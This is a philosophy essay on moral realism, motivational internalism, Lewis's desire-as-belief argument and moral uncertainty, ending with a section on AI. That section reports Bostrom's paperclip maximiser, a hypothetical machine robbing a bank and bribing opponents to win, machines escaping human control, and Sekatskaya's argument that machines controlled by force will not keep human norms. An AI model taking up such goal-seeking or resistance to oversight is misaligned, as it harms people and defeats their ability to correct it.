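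In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Kyriacou (2018) argue that Heathwood's definition is secretly normative. As Heathwood describes their example, you walk past a small sign without noticing it, enter a room and seem to see a table. The sign warned that the table is only a realistic painting. It still seems reasonable for you to believe that there is a table, so apparently we have to count only the evidence you *ought* to take into account, which excludes the sign. That "ought" would make the definition normative. Heathwood answers that a sign you never noticed isn't part of your evidence. He also denies that a claim's being likely given someone's evidence is normative. Similarly, what follows logically from your beliefs depends on what you believe, but whether it follows is an objective matter.

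Heathwood seems right that Sally's remark is very odd, but Gideon doesn't say anything like it. He agrees that common descent is likely given his evidence, and he may agree that his own belief is "unreasonable" if the word means only that the belief is unlikely given that evidence. He asks why he should believe what is likely. If Heathwood's definition is complete, Miriam can only repeat that creationism is improbable, which Gideon has already admitted. Someone who thinks Gideon is still ignoring a reason therefore believes that reasons for belief involve more than probability, and can use this to defend Cuneo's argument.

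The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that there is something more, but thinks an expressivist can explain it. He imagines an accurate book about how to catch fish. Some highly intelligent cows admire its accuracy but have no use for it, while some equally intelligent seals start to treat its facts as reasons. Facts about evidence may matter to us as facts about fishing matter to the seals, because we want to get things right, and when we tell Gideon what he "ought" to believe, we are endorsing that aim. This fits the way most people treat evidence, but the expressivist must add that we also endorse the aim on behalf of Gideon, who doesn't share it. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why we couldn't do the same in the case of Carl and the starving family.

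### Cowie's dilemma

Cowie argues that Cuneo's strategy fails whether or not Heathwood is right. Suppose a departure board lists your train as leaving at 8.25. Either this evidence is itself a categorical reason to believe that the train leaves then, or it isn't.

If the evidence isn't itself a categorical reason, someone who agrees with Mackie can accept the evidence and deny that you have any such reason. She already denies that torturing innocent people is wrong, so she is unlikely to mind denying this too. If the evidence is itself a categorical reason, then we have explained this reason in terms of probabilities, which scientists use all the time. Nobody has given a similarly convincing explanation of moral reasons, so Mackie could object to moral reasons without objecting to reasons for belief.

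In *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland (2016) replies that the argument can work if moral reasons and reasons for belief involve fundamentally the same relation. The departure board counts in favour of believing something, and a stranger's hunger counts in favour of doing something. If the board can count in favour of a belief whatever we want, it would be strange if the hunger could not count in favour of an action whatever we want. Cowie offers several explanations of why this might be so. For instance, people may be unable to act without a desire, though they can form beliefs without one. Belief may also aim at truth, while action has no similar aim that leads to morality.

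These are real differences, but Cowie can use the one about desire only if he assumes that reasons for action must be able to move us through our desires. That is close to Bernard Williams's view of reasons, and anyone who accepts it already has an argument against categorical reasons for action.

*Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, a reply to Cowie, argues that it is absurd to say "I have evidence that p but no reason to believe it", and that this absurdity shows the norms of belief to be categorical. Heathwood could agree that the remark is absurd, because on his view a reason to believe something is just evidence for it, so the remark contradicts itself. The absurdity therefore supports Cuneo only if having a reason to believe something involves more than having evidence for it.

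Cowie's dilemma shows that Cuneo can't force a determined sceptic to give in. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* similarly concludes that objections to rejecting the argument will do little to move people who already doubt that there are any categorical norms. But many people who find moral reasons mysterious think that Gideon has a reason to change his mind, whatever he wants, and Cuneo's argument gives them grounds to reconsider their doubts about moral reasons.

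### Streumer's acceptance

Bart Streumer accepts that either moral reasons and reasons for belief both exist or neither does, and he concludes that neither does. In "Can We Believe the Error Theory?" (2013) and *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), he defends an error theory about all normative judgements. On this view there are no reasons for action or belief, so nobody has a reason to give up creationism or to accept Streumer's theory.

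Cuneo thinks that it is self-defeating to deny that there are reasons for belief, because people who defend this view usually want to say that we are justified in accepting it. But the view doesn't contradict itself. If there are no reasons for belief, there is no reason to believe the view, but it may still be true. Cowie mentions Streumer among several philosophers who answer this way, and points out that they can also accept that some claims are evidence for others. They just deny that evidence gives us categorical reasons.

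Streumer even argues that we can't believe his theory. He thinks we can't believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it. Anyone who understood the theory well enough would see that it implies there is no reason to believe it, and so couldn't fully accept it. Streumer claims this helps him, because it explains why his theory seems so incredible even if it is true. This may explain our resistance, but it doesn't count in favour of the theory, since we would resist it just as much if it were false.

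Another philosopher, Jonas Olson, takes the milder view that people can have reasons that depend on their goals. If you want to know the truth about morality, you may have a reason to believe Mackie. Gideon, who doesn't want to know the truth about species, would still have no such reason to give up creationism.

In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie (2014) tries to turn the charge of self-defeat against Cuneo. If we are confident that there are reasons for belief because denying them is self-defeating, Cowie argues, then they differ from moral reasons, which we can deny without self-defeat. Defenders of Cuneo's approach reply that this concedes too much, because if there are categorical reasons for belief, Mackie can't reject moral reasons merely for being categorical.

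Streumer's argument depends on difficult claims about what properties are and when two of them are identical. The best answer is that it seems much more certain that Gideon's belief is unjustified than that all of these claims are true, so it is more reasonable to think that one of them is mistaken. This won't refute Streumer on his own terms, because he would deny that anything is more reasonable than anything else.

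Streumer's theory also helps Carl less than it seems to. If it is true, Carl has no reason to help the starving, but he can't call Ruth irrational for believing that she has duties to strangers, because no belief would be irrational, including Gideon's belief in separate creation.

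## Would a rational agent who knew the moral truth care about it?

Suppose Ruth wins the argument. There are moral truths, and Carl now knows that he ought to give his £100 to the starving family. He may still not want to give it.

Motivational internalists think that Carl can't sincerely judge that he ought to give without being at least somewhat inclined to give. Some say this holds only if he is rational. Motivational externalists think that a moral belief moves people only if they also have a separate desire, such as a wish to do what is right.

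### Knowing and not caring

Internalists can point to how people's motivations change when their moral judgments do. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith describes a man who means to vote for a libertarian party until a friend convinces him that its values are wrong and that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If he is a decent person, we expect him to start wanting to vote for them.

Externalists reply that a decent person already wants to do what is right, and that the friend only changed his belief about what that is. Similarly, someone who wants gin reaches for a different bottle when he learns that the first one holds petrol. Smith objects that this makes good people sound cold. If Ruth, who wants the family to eat, fed them only because she wanted to do the right thing, whatever it might be, Smith would say she had made a fetish of morality. But Ruth could care about the family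 and also want to do what is right, and the second desire would be useful whenever she was unsure or had just changed her mind.

Depression is a problem for the strictest internalists. Michael Stocker pointed out in 1979 that people in despair can lose all desire to do things they still consider good. If Ruth's mother died, Ruth might spend months unable to care about anyone, while still believing that she ought to help the starving. Most internalists therefore say only that *rational* people are moved by their moral judgements, and count Ruth's despair as a temporary failure of practical reason. This is plausible, but they need an independent account of what makes a person rational. If "rational" just means "moved by one's moral judgements", their claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about Carl from it.

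Carl isn't depressed. R. M. Hare explained people like him by saying that they use "ought" in inverted commas. An atheist may say that it is a sin to miss Mass, meaning only that Catholics think so. Likewise, Carl may mean only that most people would say he ought to give. David Brink answered in 1989 that an amoralist can have moral opinions of his own. Carl might disagree with common opinion and still not care. He might think that most people are far too easy on themselves, that even Ruth gives too little, and that he could prove it to them.

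### Foot on etiquette

Philippa Foot thought that someone could know the moral truth and not care about it without being irrational. Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality* examines her argument from "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), which compares morality with etiquette. One rule of etiquette is to answer an invitation in the third person if it was written in the third person. The rule applies even to a guest who thinks it is silly. If he replies "See you there!", he has broken the rule, but he may have had no reason to follow it.

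Foot thought moral rules were similar. Carl can't escape his duty to the family by not caring about them, but he may have no reason to do his duty. She wrote that someone who rejects morality on these grounds "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She thought morality was less trivial than etiquette, and that people who care about justice and about one another have plenty of reason to be moral. She hoped they would think of themselves as volunteers in a good cause.

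The coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer, is a harder case for internalists than Carl. If he learned that torture is wrong, internalists would have to say that he would become at least slightly reluctant to torture people, or that he was irrational or hadn't really understood. Sharon Street avoids this difficulty because she thinks no moral truths are independent of what people value, so there are none for Caligula to discover that conflict with his own values. A realist who rejects internalism can say that Caligula knows torture is wrong and still feels no reluctance. But we can also describe someone who has found the largest prime number, although there isn't one, so being able to describe such a Caligula doesn't show that he is possible.

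### Ted Bundy and the psychopaths

In *On Rational Amoralists*, Zavaliy (2012) discusses the American serial killer Ted Bundy, who gave a rather sophisticated justification for his crimes. Zavaliy argues that philosophers who call such people irrational face a dilemma. If they mean that amoralists are bad at getting what they want, they ignore research on how intelligent some amoralists are. If they mean that amoralists have the wrong ultimate ends, they must appeal to reasons unconnected with the person's own goals and values. Zavaliy considers such reasons controversial and thinks they leave the person alienated from what he supposedly has reason to do.

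The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because clever people can be bad at looking after themselves. Bundy turned down a plea bargain that would have spared his life, and Florida executed him in 1989. He also isn't clearly an amoralist in the relevant sense, since a man who justifies his murders disputes that they were wrong, whereas Carl admits that he ought to give.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair studied whether psychopaths understand morality. He interviewed ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the rules allowed it, but that talking wouldn't be. The psychopaths tended to say that both would still be wrong. If they can't tell morality from convention, they may not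 be making moral judgements at all, in which case they aren't counterexamples to internalism.

But Blair's psychopaths may have been trying to make a good impression by condemning everything. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to prevent this by telling 109 prisoners that most people would consider half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others did. This suggests that psychopaths know what other people consider wrong. It doesn't show that they consider those acts wrong themselves, so an internalist can still say that they use moral words in inverted commas.

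There is also some evidence that psychopaths reason badly about their own interests. Joseph Newman and his colleagues reported in 1987 that psychopathic prisoners kept playing a card game for too long as their chances of winning fell, and so lost more money than other prisoners. But they did about as well as the others when they could see a record of their results and had to wait five seconds before playing again. Nothing suggests that these changes also made them kinder. Studies of prisoners also leave out psychopaths who are careful enough to stay out of prison.

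### Worsnip on two ways of being irrational

Worsnip thinks Foot's argument depends on using "irrational" in two senses. He reconstructs it like this:

1. If everyone had reason to obey moral requirements, whatever they wanted, it would be irrational to violate them.
2. It isn't necessarily irrational to violate them.
3. So people don't necessarily have reason to obey them.

The first premise is plausible only if "irrational" means failing to respond to one's reasons, which is substantive irrationality. But Foot supports the second premise by describing irrational actions as those that defeat a person's own purposes, which is a kind of structural irrationality. Carl isn't defeating his own purposes, but it doesn't follow that he is responding well to his reasons. Worsnip finds the same shift between senses of "irrational" in Williams, who called it "bluff" to accuse someone of irrationality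 for ignoring a supposed reason that has no basis in his own motives.

Worsnip thinks gross immorality is substantively irrational but needn't be structurally irrational. He makes an exception for people who are ignorant through no fault of their own. If you have no way of knowing that your fish contains salmonella, you aren't irrational to eat it, and the same may be true of someone who acts immorally because of misleading evidence about right and wrong.

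Worsnip supports the first half of his view by comparing two people. One thinks the earth is flat. He knows that scientists disagree but believes they are all part of a conspiracy. His beliefs fit together, but nearly everyone would call him irrational, because he fails to see that the scientists' testimony is a reason to change his mind. The other, Ben, wants to avoid doing anything wrong. He knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering but believes, without good grounds, that such suffering hardly matters. If eating meat is wrong, Ben also knows about a decisive reason and fails to see it as one. Worsnip concludes that Ben is irrational in the same way.

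Some philosophers have tried to define rationality so that immoral people needn't count as irrational. Errol Lord says that people are irrational only if they ignore reasons that they know how to use, and that knowing how to use a reason requires some disposition to respond to it. Someone like Carl has no such disposition, but neither does the flat-earther, so Lord would have to say that the flat-earther isn't irrational either. Benjamin Kiesewetter says that an attitude is irrational only if no possible evidence could support it. Worsnip points out that this can give perverse results. Starting a nuclear war might do more good than harm in some possible situation, so intending to start one wouldn't be irrational. But if we always ought to do whatever is impartially best, then it could never be right to favour a relative slightly over a stranger whom we could benefit more, so intending to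 favour the relative would be irrational.

These are good objections, but the comparison with the flat-earther counts against Carl only if he already has a moral reason. Worsnip thinks anyone who accepts that there are moral requirements but denies that they give us reasons should explain why. Foot could reply that etiquette also has requirements, and we don't find it mysterious when someone has no reason to follow them.

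In *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, Dorsey (2012) thinks that we usually have some reason not to be rude, and uses this to argue that morality isn't always decisive. In one example, Sarah has promised a friend that, as a political gesture, she will greet the Queen of England with "Hey there, Queensie!" Breaking the promise would make people slightly less happy overall. Morality seems to favour the greeting, but Dorsey finds it absurd to say that Sarah would be irrational to follow protocol instead. In another example, Andrea leaves for a distant university though her bereaved parents badly need her at home. Dorsey thinks she may be acting wrongly and still be justified in going, because it matters so much to her.

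One could answer that morality allows Andrea some freedom to live her own life. But if Dorsey is right, Carl could know that he ought to give, accept that this is a reason, and still rationally keep his money. However, he would have to show that his reasons for keeping it are strong enough, and £100 he hardly needs seems to matter much less than a month of food. Dorsey sets aside cases where the immoral choice would be truly awful.

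Carl's indifference would be incoherent if he believed that he had most reason, all things considered, to give the money and deliberately kept it anyway. He would be acting against his own judgement, which most philosophers count as structurally irrational. But an amoralist can accept that giving is morally required and deny that he has most reason to do it, so to show that Carl is incoherent, we must also convince him that he has most reason to give.

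Julia Markovits tries to avoid this extra step in *Moral Reason* (2014), using an argument a little like Korsgaard's. She starts with any end at all, such as flossing regularly. She argues that it is incoherent to value flossing without valuing healthy teeth, or to value healthy teeth without valuing freedom from pain or a longer life. She then argues that it is incoherent to value these without valuing oneself, or to value oneself without valuing humanity.

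Worsnip objects that none of these combinations is incoherent in the way that Ravi's beliefs about taxes are. You can see that Ravi's beliefs conflict even if you have no opinion about taxes. But to see what is wrong with someone who values flossing and doesn't care about his teeth, you have to know that flossing has little else to recommend it. If he values flossing for its own sake, he is eccentric but coherent. Carl can also be coherent if he values himself and nobody outside his own circle.

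### Could a desire just be a belief?

If wanting something were just believing it to be good, nobody could know what is good without wanting it. In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis set out to refute a precise version of the idea that desires are beliefs of this kind. Lewis was a Humean, who held that desire alone moves us and that we use our beliefs only to work out how to get what we desire.

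Write A for some proposition, Å for "A is good", C(A) for how confident an agent is that A is true, and V(A) for how much she wants it to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis Lewis attacks is that, for every rational agent:

V(A) = C(Å)

Bradley and List (2009) restate his argument simply in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. Suppose A is "The council will build a bypass", and Ruth has no idea whether the council will build it or whether it would be good.

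1. By the thesis, Ruth wants the bypass exactly as much as she is confident that it would be good.
2. Lewis assumes that learning that A is true doesn't change how much a rational agent values A. Bradley and List call this the invariance requirement.
3. If Ruth learned that the council will build the bypass, her confidence that it is good would become C(Å | A). By the thesis, she would then value the bypass at C(Å | A).
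4. By invariance, this must equal the value she gave it before. So C(Å | A) = C(Å), which means that A and Å are independent.
5. This has to remain true whatever else Ruth learns.

At first it is true. Ruth considers four cases equally likely. Then a reliable official tells her that this council never builds anything good, so she learns that A and Å aren't both true.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
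| They build it, and it is good | 1/4 | 0 |
| They build it, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They don't build it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| They don't build it, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before the official spoke, C(Å) and C(Å | A) were both 1/2. Now C(Å) is 1/3, but C(Å | A) is 0. The thesis implies that Ruth values the bypass at 1/3, and that she would value it at 0 if she learned that the council was going to build it. Invariance rules out this change in value. Lewis concluded that the thesis was false, since he wouldn't give up the ordinary rules for revising beliefs.

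The example also suggests a repair. If Ruth knows that the council will build the bypass only if it is bad, she shouldn't hope that they build it, so 0 seems the right value. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed that we measure desire by conditional belief:

V(A) = C(Å | A)

This gives 0 as soon as the official has spoken, and learning A can't change it, because Ruth already assumed A when she calculated it. But a Humean can accept the formula as a description of anyone who wants good things to happen. It specifies how Ruth's hopes should follow her beliefs, but doesn't settle whether Carl must have any such hopes.

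Other critics reject invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news of it would be. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that this theory contradicts invariance. Suppose Ruth prefers having the bypass to not having it by 20 points, and that news she already has is worth 0. If she thinks the council is 50% likely to build it, hearing that they will is worth 10 to her. If she thinks they are 90% likely to, the same news is worth only 2, and its value approaches 0 as she approaches certainty.

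Bradley and List show that the thesis and invariance are compatible if opinions about facts are independent of opinions about values. Suppose Ruth's opinions are independent in this way. Learning an ordinary fact, such as that the council has hired some engineers, may then make her more confident that it will build the bypass, but not that the bypass would be good. The official's remark, however, connects the two kinds of opinion. In such cases, Bradley and List think we should expect Ruth's evaluation to change when she learns that A is true, so we have no reason to insist on invariance.

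In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek try to answer Lewis's argument against the thesis by using causal decision theory, which assesses an act by what it would bring about rather than what it is evidence for. They also suggest that Lewis may have refuted the thesis only for impossibly idealised agents. Lewis preferred causal decision theory as a guide to action, but Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that he kept Jeffrey's theory as an account of how desirable things are. For example, winning a million dollars is desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

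Hájek and Pettit prefer another reply to Lewis's proof. Lewis assumes that "A is good" means the same thing throughout, but its meaning may depend partly on the speaker's state of mind. If so, what Ruth means by it could change as her beliefs change, and the proof no longer works. Lewis thought this reply was too easy. It won't help a realist who wants to show that Carl must care about a truth that doesn't depend on his attitudes.

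The thesis also wrongly ignores *how* good something is. Suppose one charity will certainly do 10 units of good, while another has a 50% chance of doing 100 units and otherwise does nothing. If anything above 0 counts as good, Ruth is more confident that a gift to the first would be good, but she may reasonably prefer the second, which does 50 units on average. Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. He thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this, and that it is consistent with decision theory.

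Lewis's theorem damages internalism much less than he hoped. It refutes at most one exact formula, and a rational person might still have to want, in some less exact way, what she believes to be good. But a Humean can accept even a successful formula. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* quotes Michael Smith as saying that Humeans needn't deny that rationality requires certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. They deny only that a belief can itself be a desire or guarantee one. If Carl's belief didn't produce a desire, we would still have to argue about whether this made him irrational.

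### When you aren't sure what is right

Carl may never be certain that he ought to give. Jacob Ross argued in "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006) that even a small credence in a moral theory can be enough to guide action. Suppose Carl is 90% sure that nothing matters at all, including his own happiness, and 10% sure that Singer is right. If nothing matters, it makes no difference what he does, so he can ignore that possibility and choose as he would if Singer were right. If Singer's theory assigns a value of 50 to giving and 10 to keeping the money, the expected value of giving is 0.1 × 50 = 5 and that of keeping it is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

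This is a clever reply to people who think that doubts about morality entitle them to do as they please. But Carl doesn't believe that nothing matters. He believes that his own interests matter. Suppose that this view puts keeping the money at 10 and giving it away at 0. With 90% confidence in it, the calculation becomes:

Giving: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5

Keeping: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10

Carl should now keep the money, because he should give it only if he is more than 20% confident in Singer's theory. Even this threshold depends on comparing value across theories, and the axioms of expected utility don't tell us how to do that. If we multiplied all the values in Singer's theory by 100, Carl should give even if he were only 1% confident in it. A theory could then determine what he should do simply because it assigns enormous values.

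Ross's argument also assumes that Carl wants to do what the correct theory recommends, whichever theory that is. Ben does want this, so if he became 30% confident that animal suffering matters a great deal, he would have a motive to eat less meat. An amoralist can do the same calculation and accept the result, but it gives him no motive to act.

### Intelligence and final goals

Writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a machine that reasoned much better than people would discover moral truths and act on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that we can count on this. His orthogonality thesis, named in 2012, is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

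Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the thesis that intelligence can go with any goal against Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They object that people who worry about machines escaping human control use "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, when they predict the escape, but only skill at achieving goals when they say that intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics and so reconsider its goals.

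In Häggström's account, Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine built to win at Go. Bostrom's followers readily assume that it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström agrees that the machine could consider the question, but asks what standard it would use to answer. If it compared possible goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, it would nearly always keep the goal of making paperclips, except in odd cases. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer a huge number of paperclips in return. The first machine would accept for the sake of the paperclips. The first machine might also know that killing everyone would cause great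 suffering, or break the Ten Commandments, but have no goal that this knowledge would affect.

Häggström admits that there is some circularity in this, because he assumes that a very intelligent machine could have a stable goal like making paperclips in the first place. For the assumption to fail because of morality, he thinks three things must all be true:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
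- Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is. (Philosophers normally use this word for the view that moral judgements are beliefs.)
- Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows it will act on it.

If each of these claims independently has a probability of one half, the chance that all three are true is only one in eight. Häggström's internalism is also much stronger than the usual kind. Most internalists say that moral judgements bring *some* motivation, which would allow a machine to be slightly inclined to spare people but much more inclined to make paperclips. Even if all three claims were true, the result might not be good for us. Bostrom points out that if morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a machine that acted on it might replace human beings with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

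In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He thinks this is part of what makes them intelligent, because values help them focus on what is relevant. Without values, any mind would face the "frame problem" of having far too many possible consequences to check.

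This may well be true of the systems people have built so far, but the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. The values that make something relevant also needn't be moral. Edna loves acorns, so she notices oak trees and ignores nearly everything else. Heylighen also says that language models take their goals from their users' requests. If so, the same intelligence can serve many different goals, which seems close to what Bostrom had in mind.

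Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful about moral truth. One of her three routes to machines that share our values is "natural alignment", in which they discover the same values for themselves, perhaps because moral realism is true. But she thinks this will fail if people try to control the machines by force, because independent agents won't willingly keep norms that others use to suppress them. If she is right, knowing the moral truth wouldn't be enough to make a machine follow it, since its own interests could conflict with it. Sekatskaya recommends a social contract that benefits both sides. Like Gauthier's bargains, it would give the machines a reason to treat us well as long as we had something to offer them.
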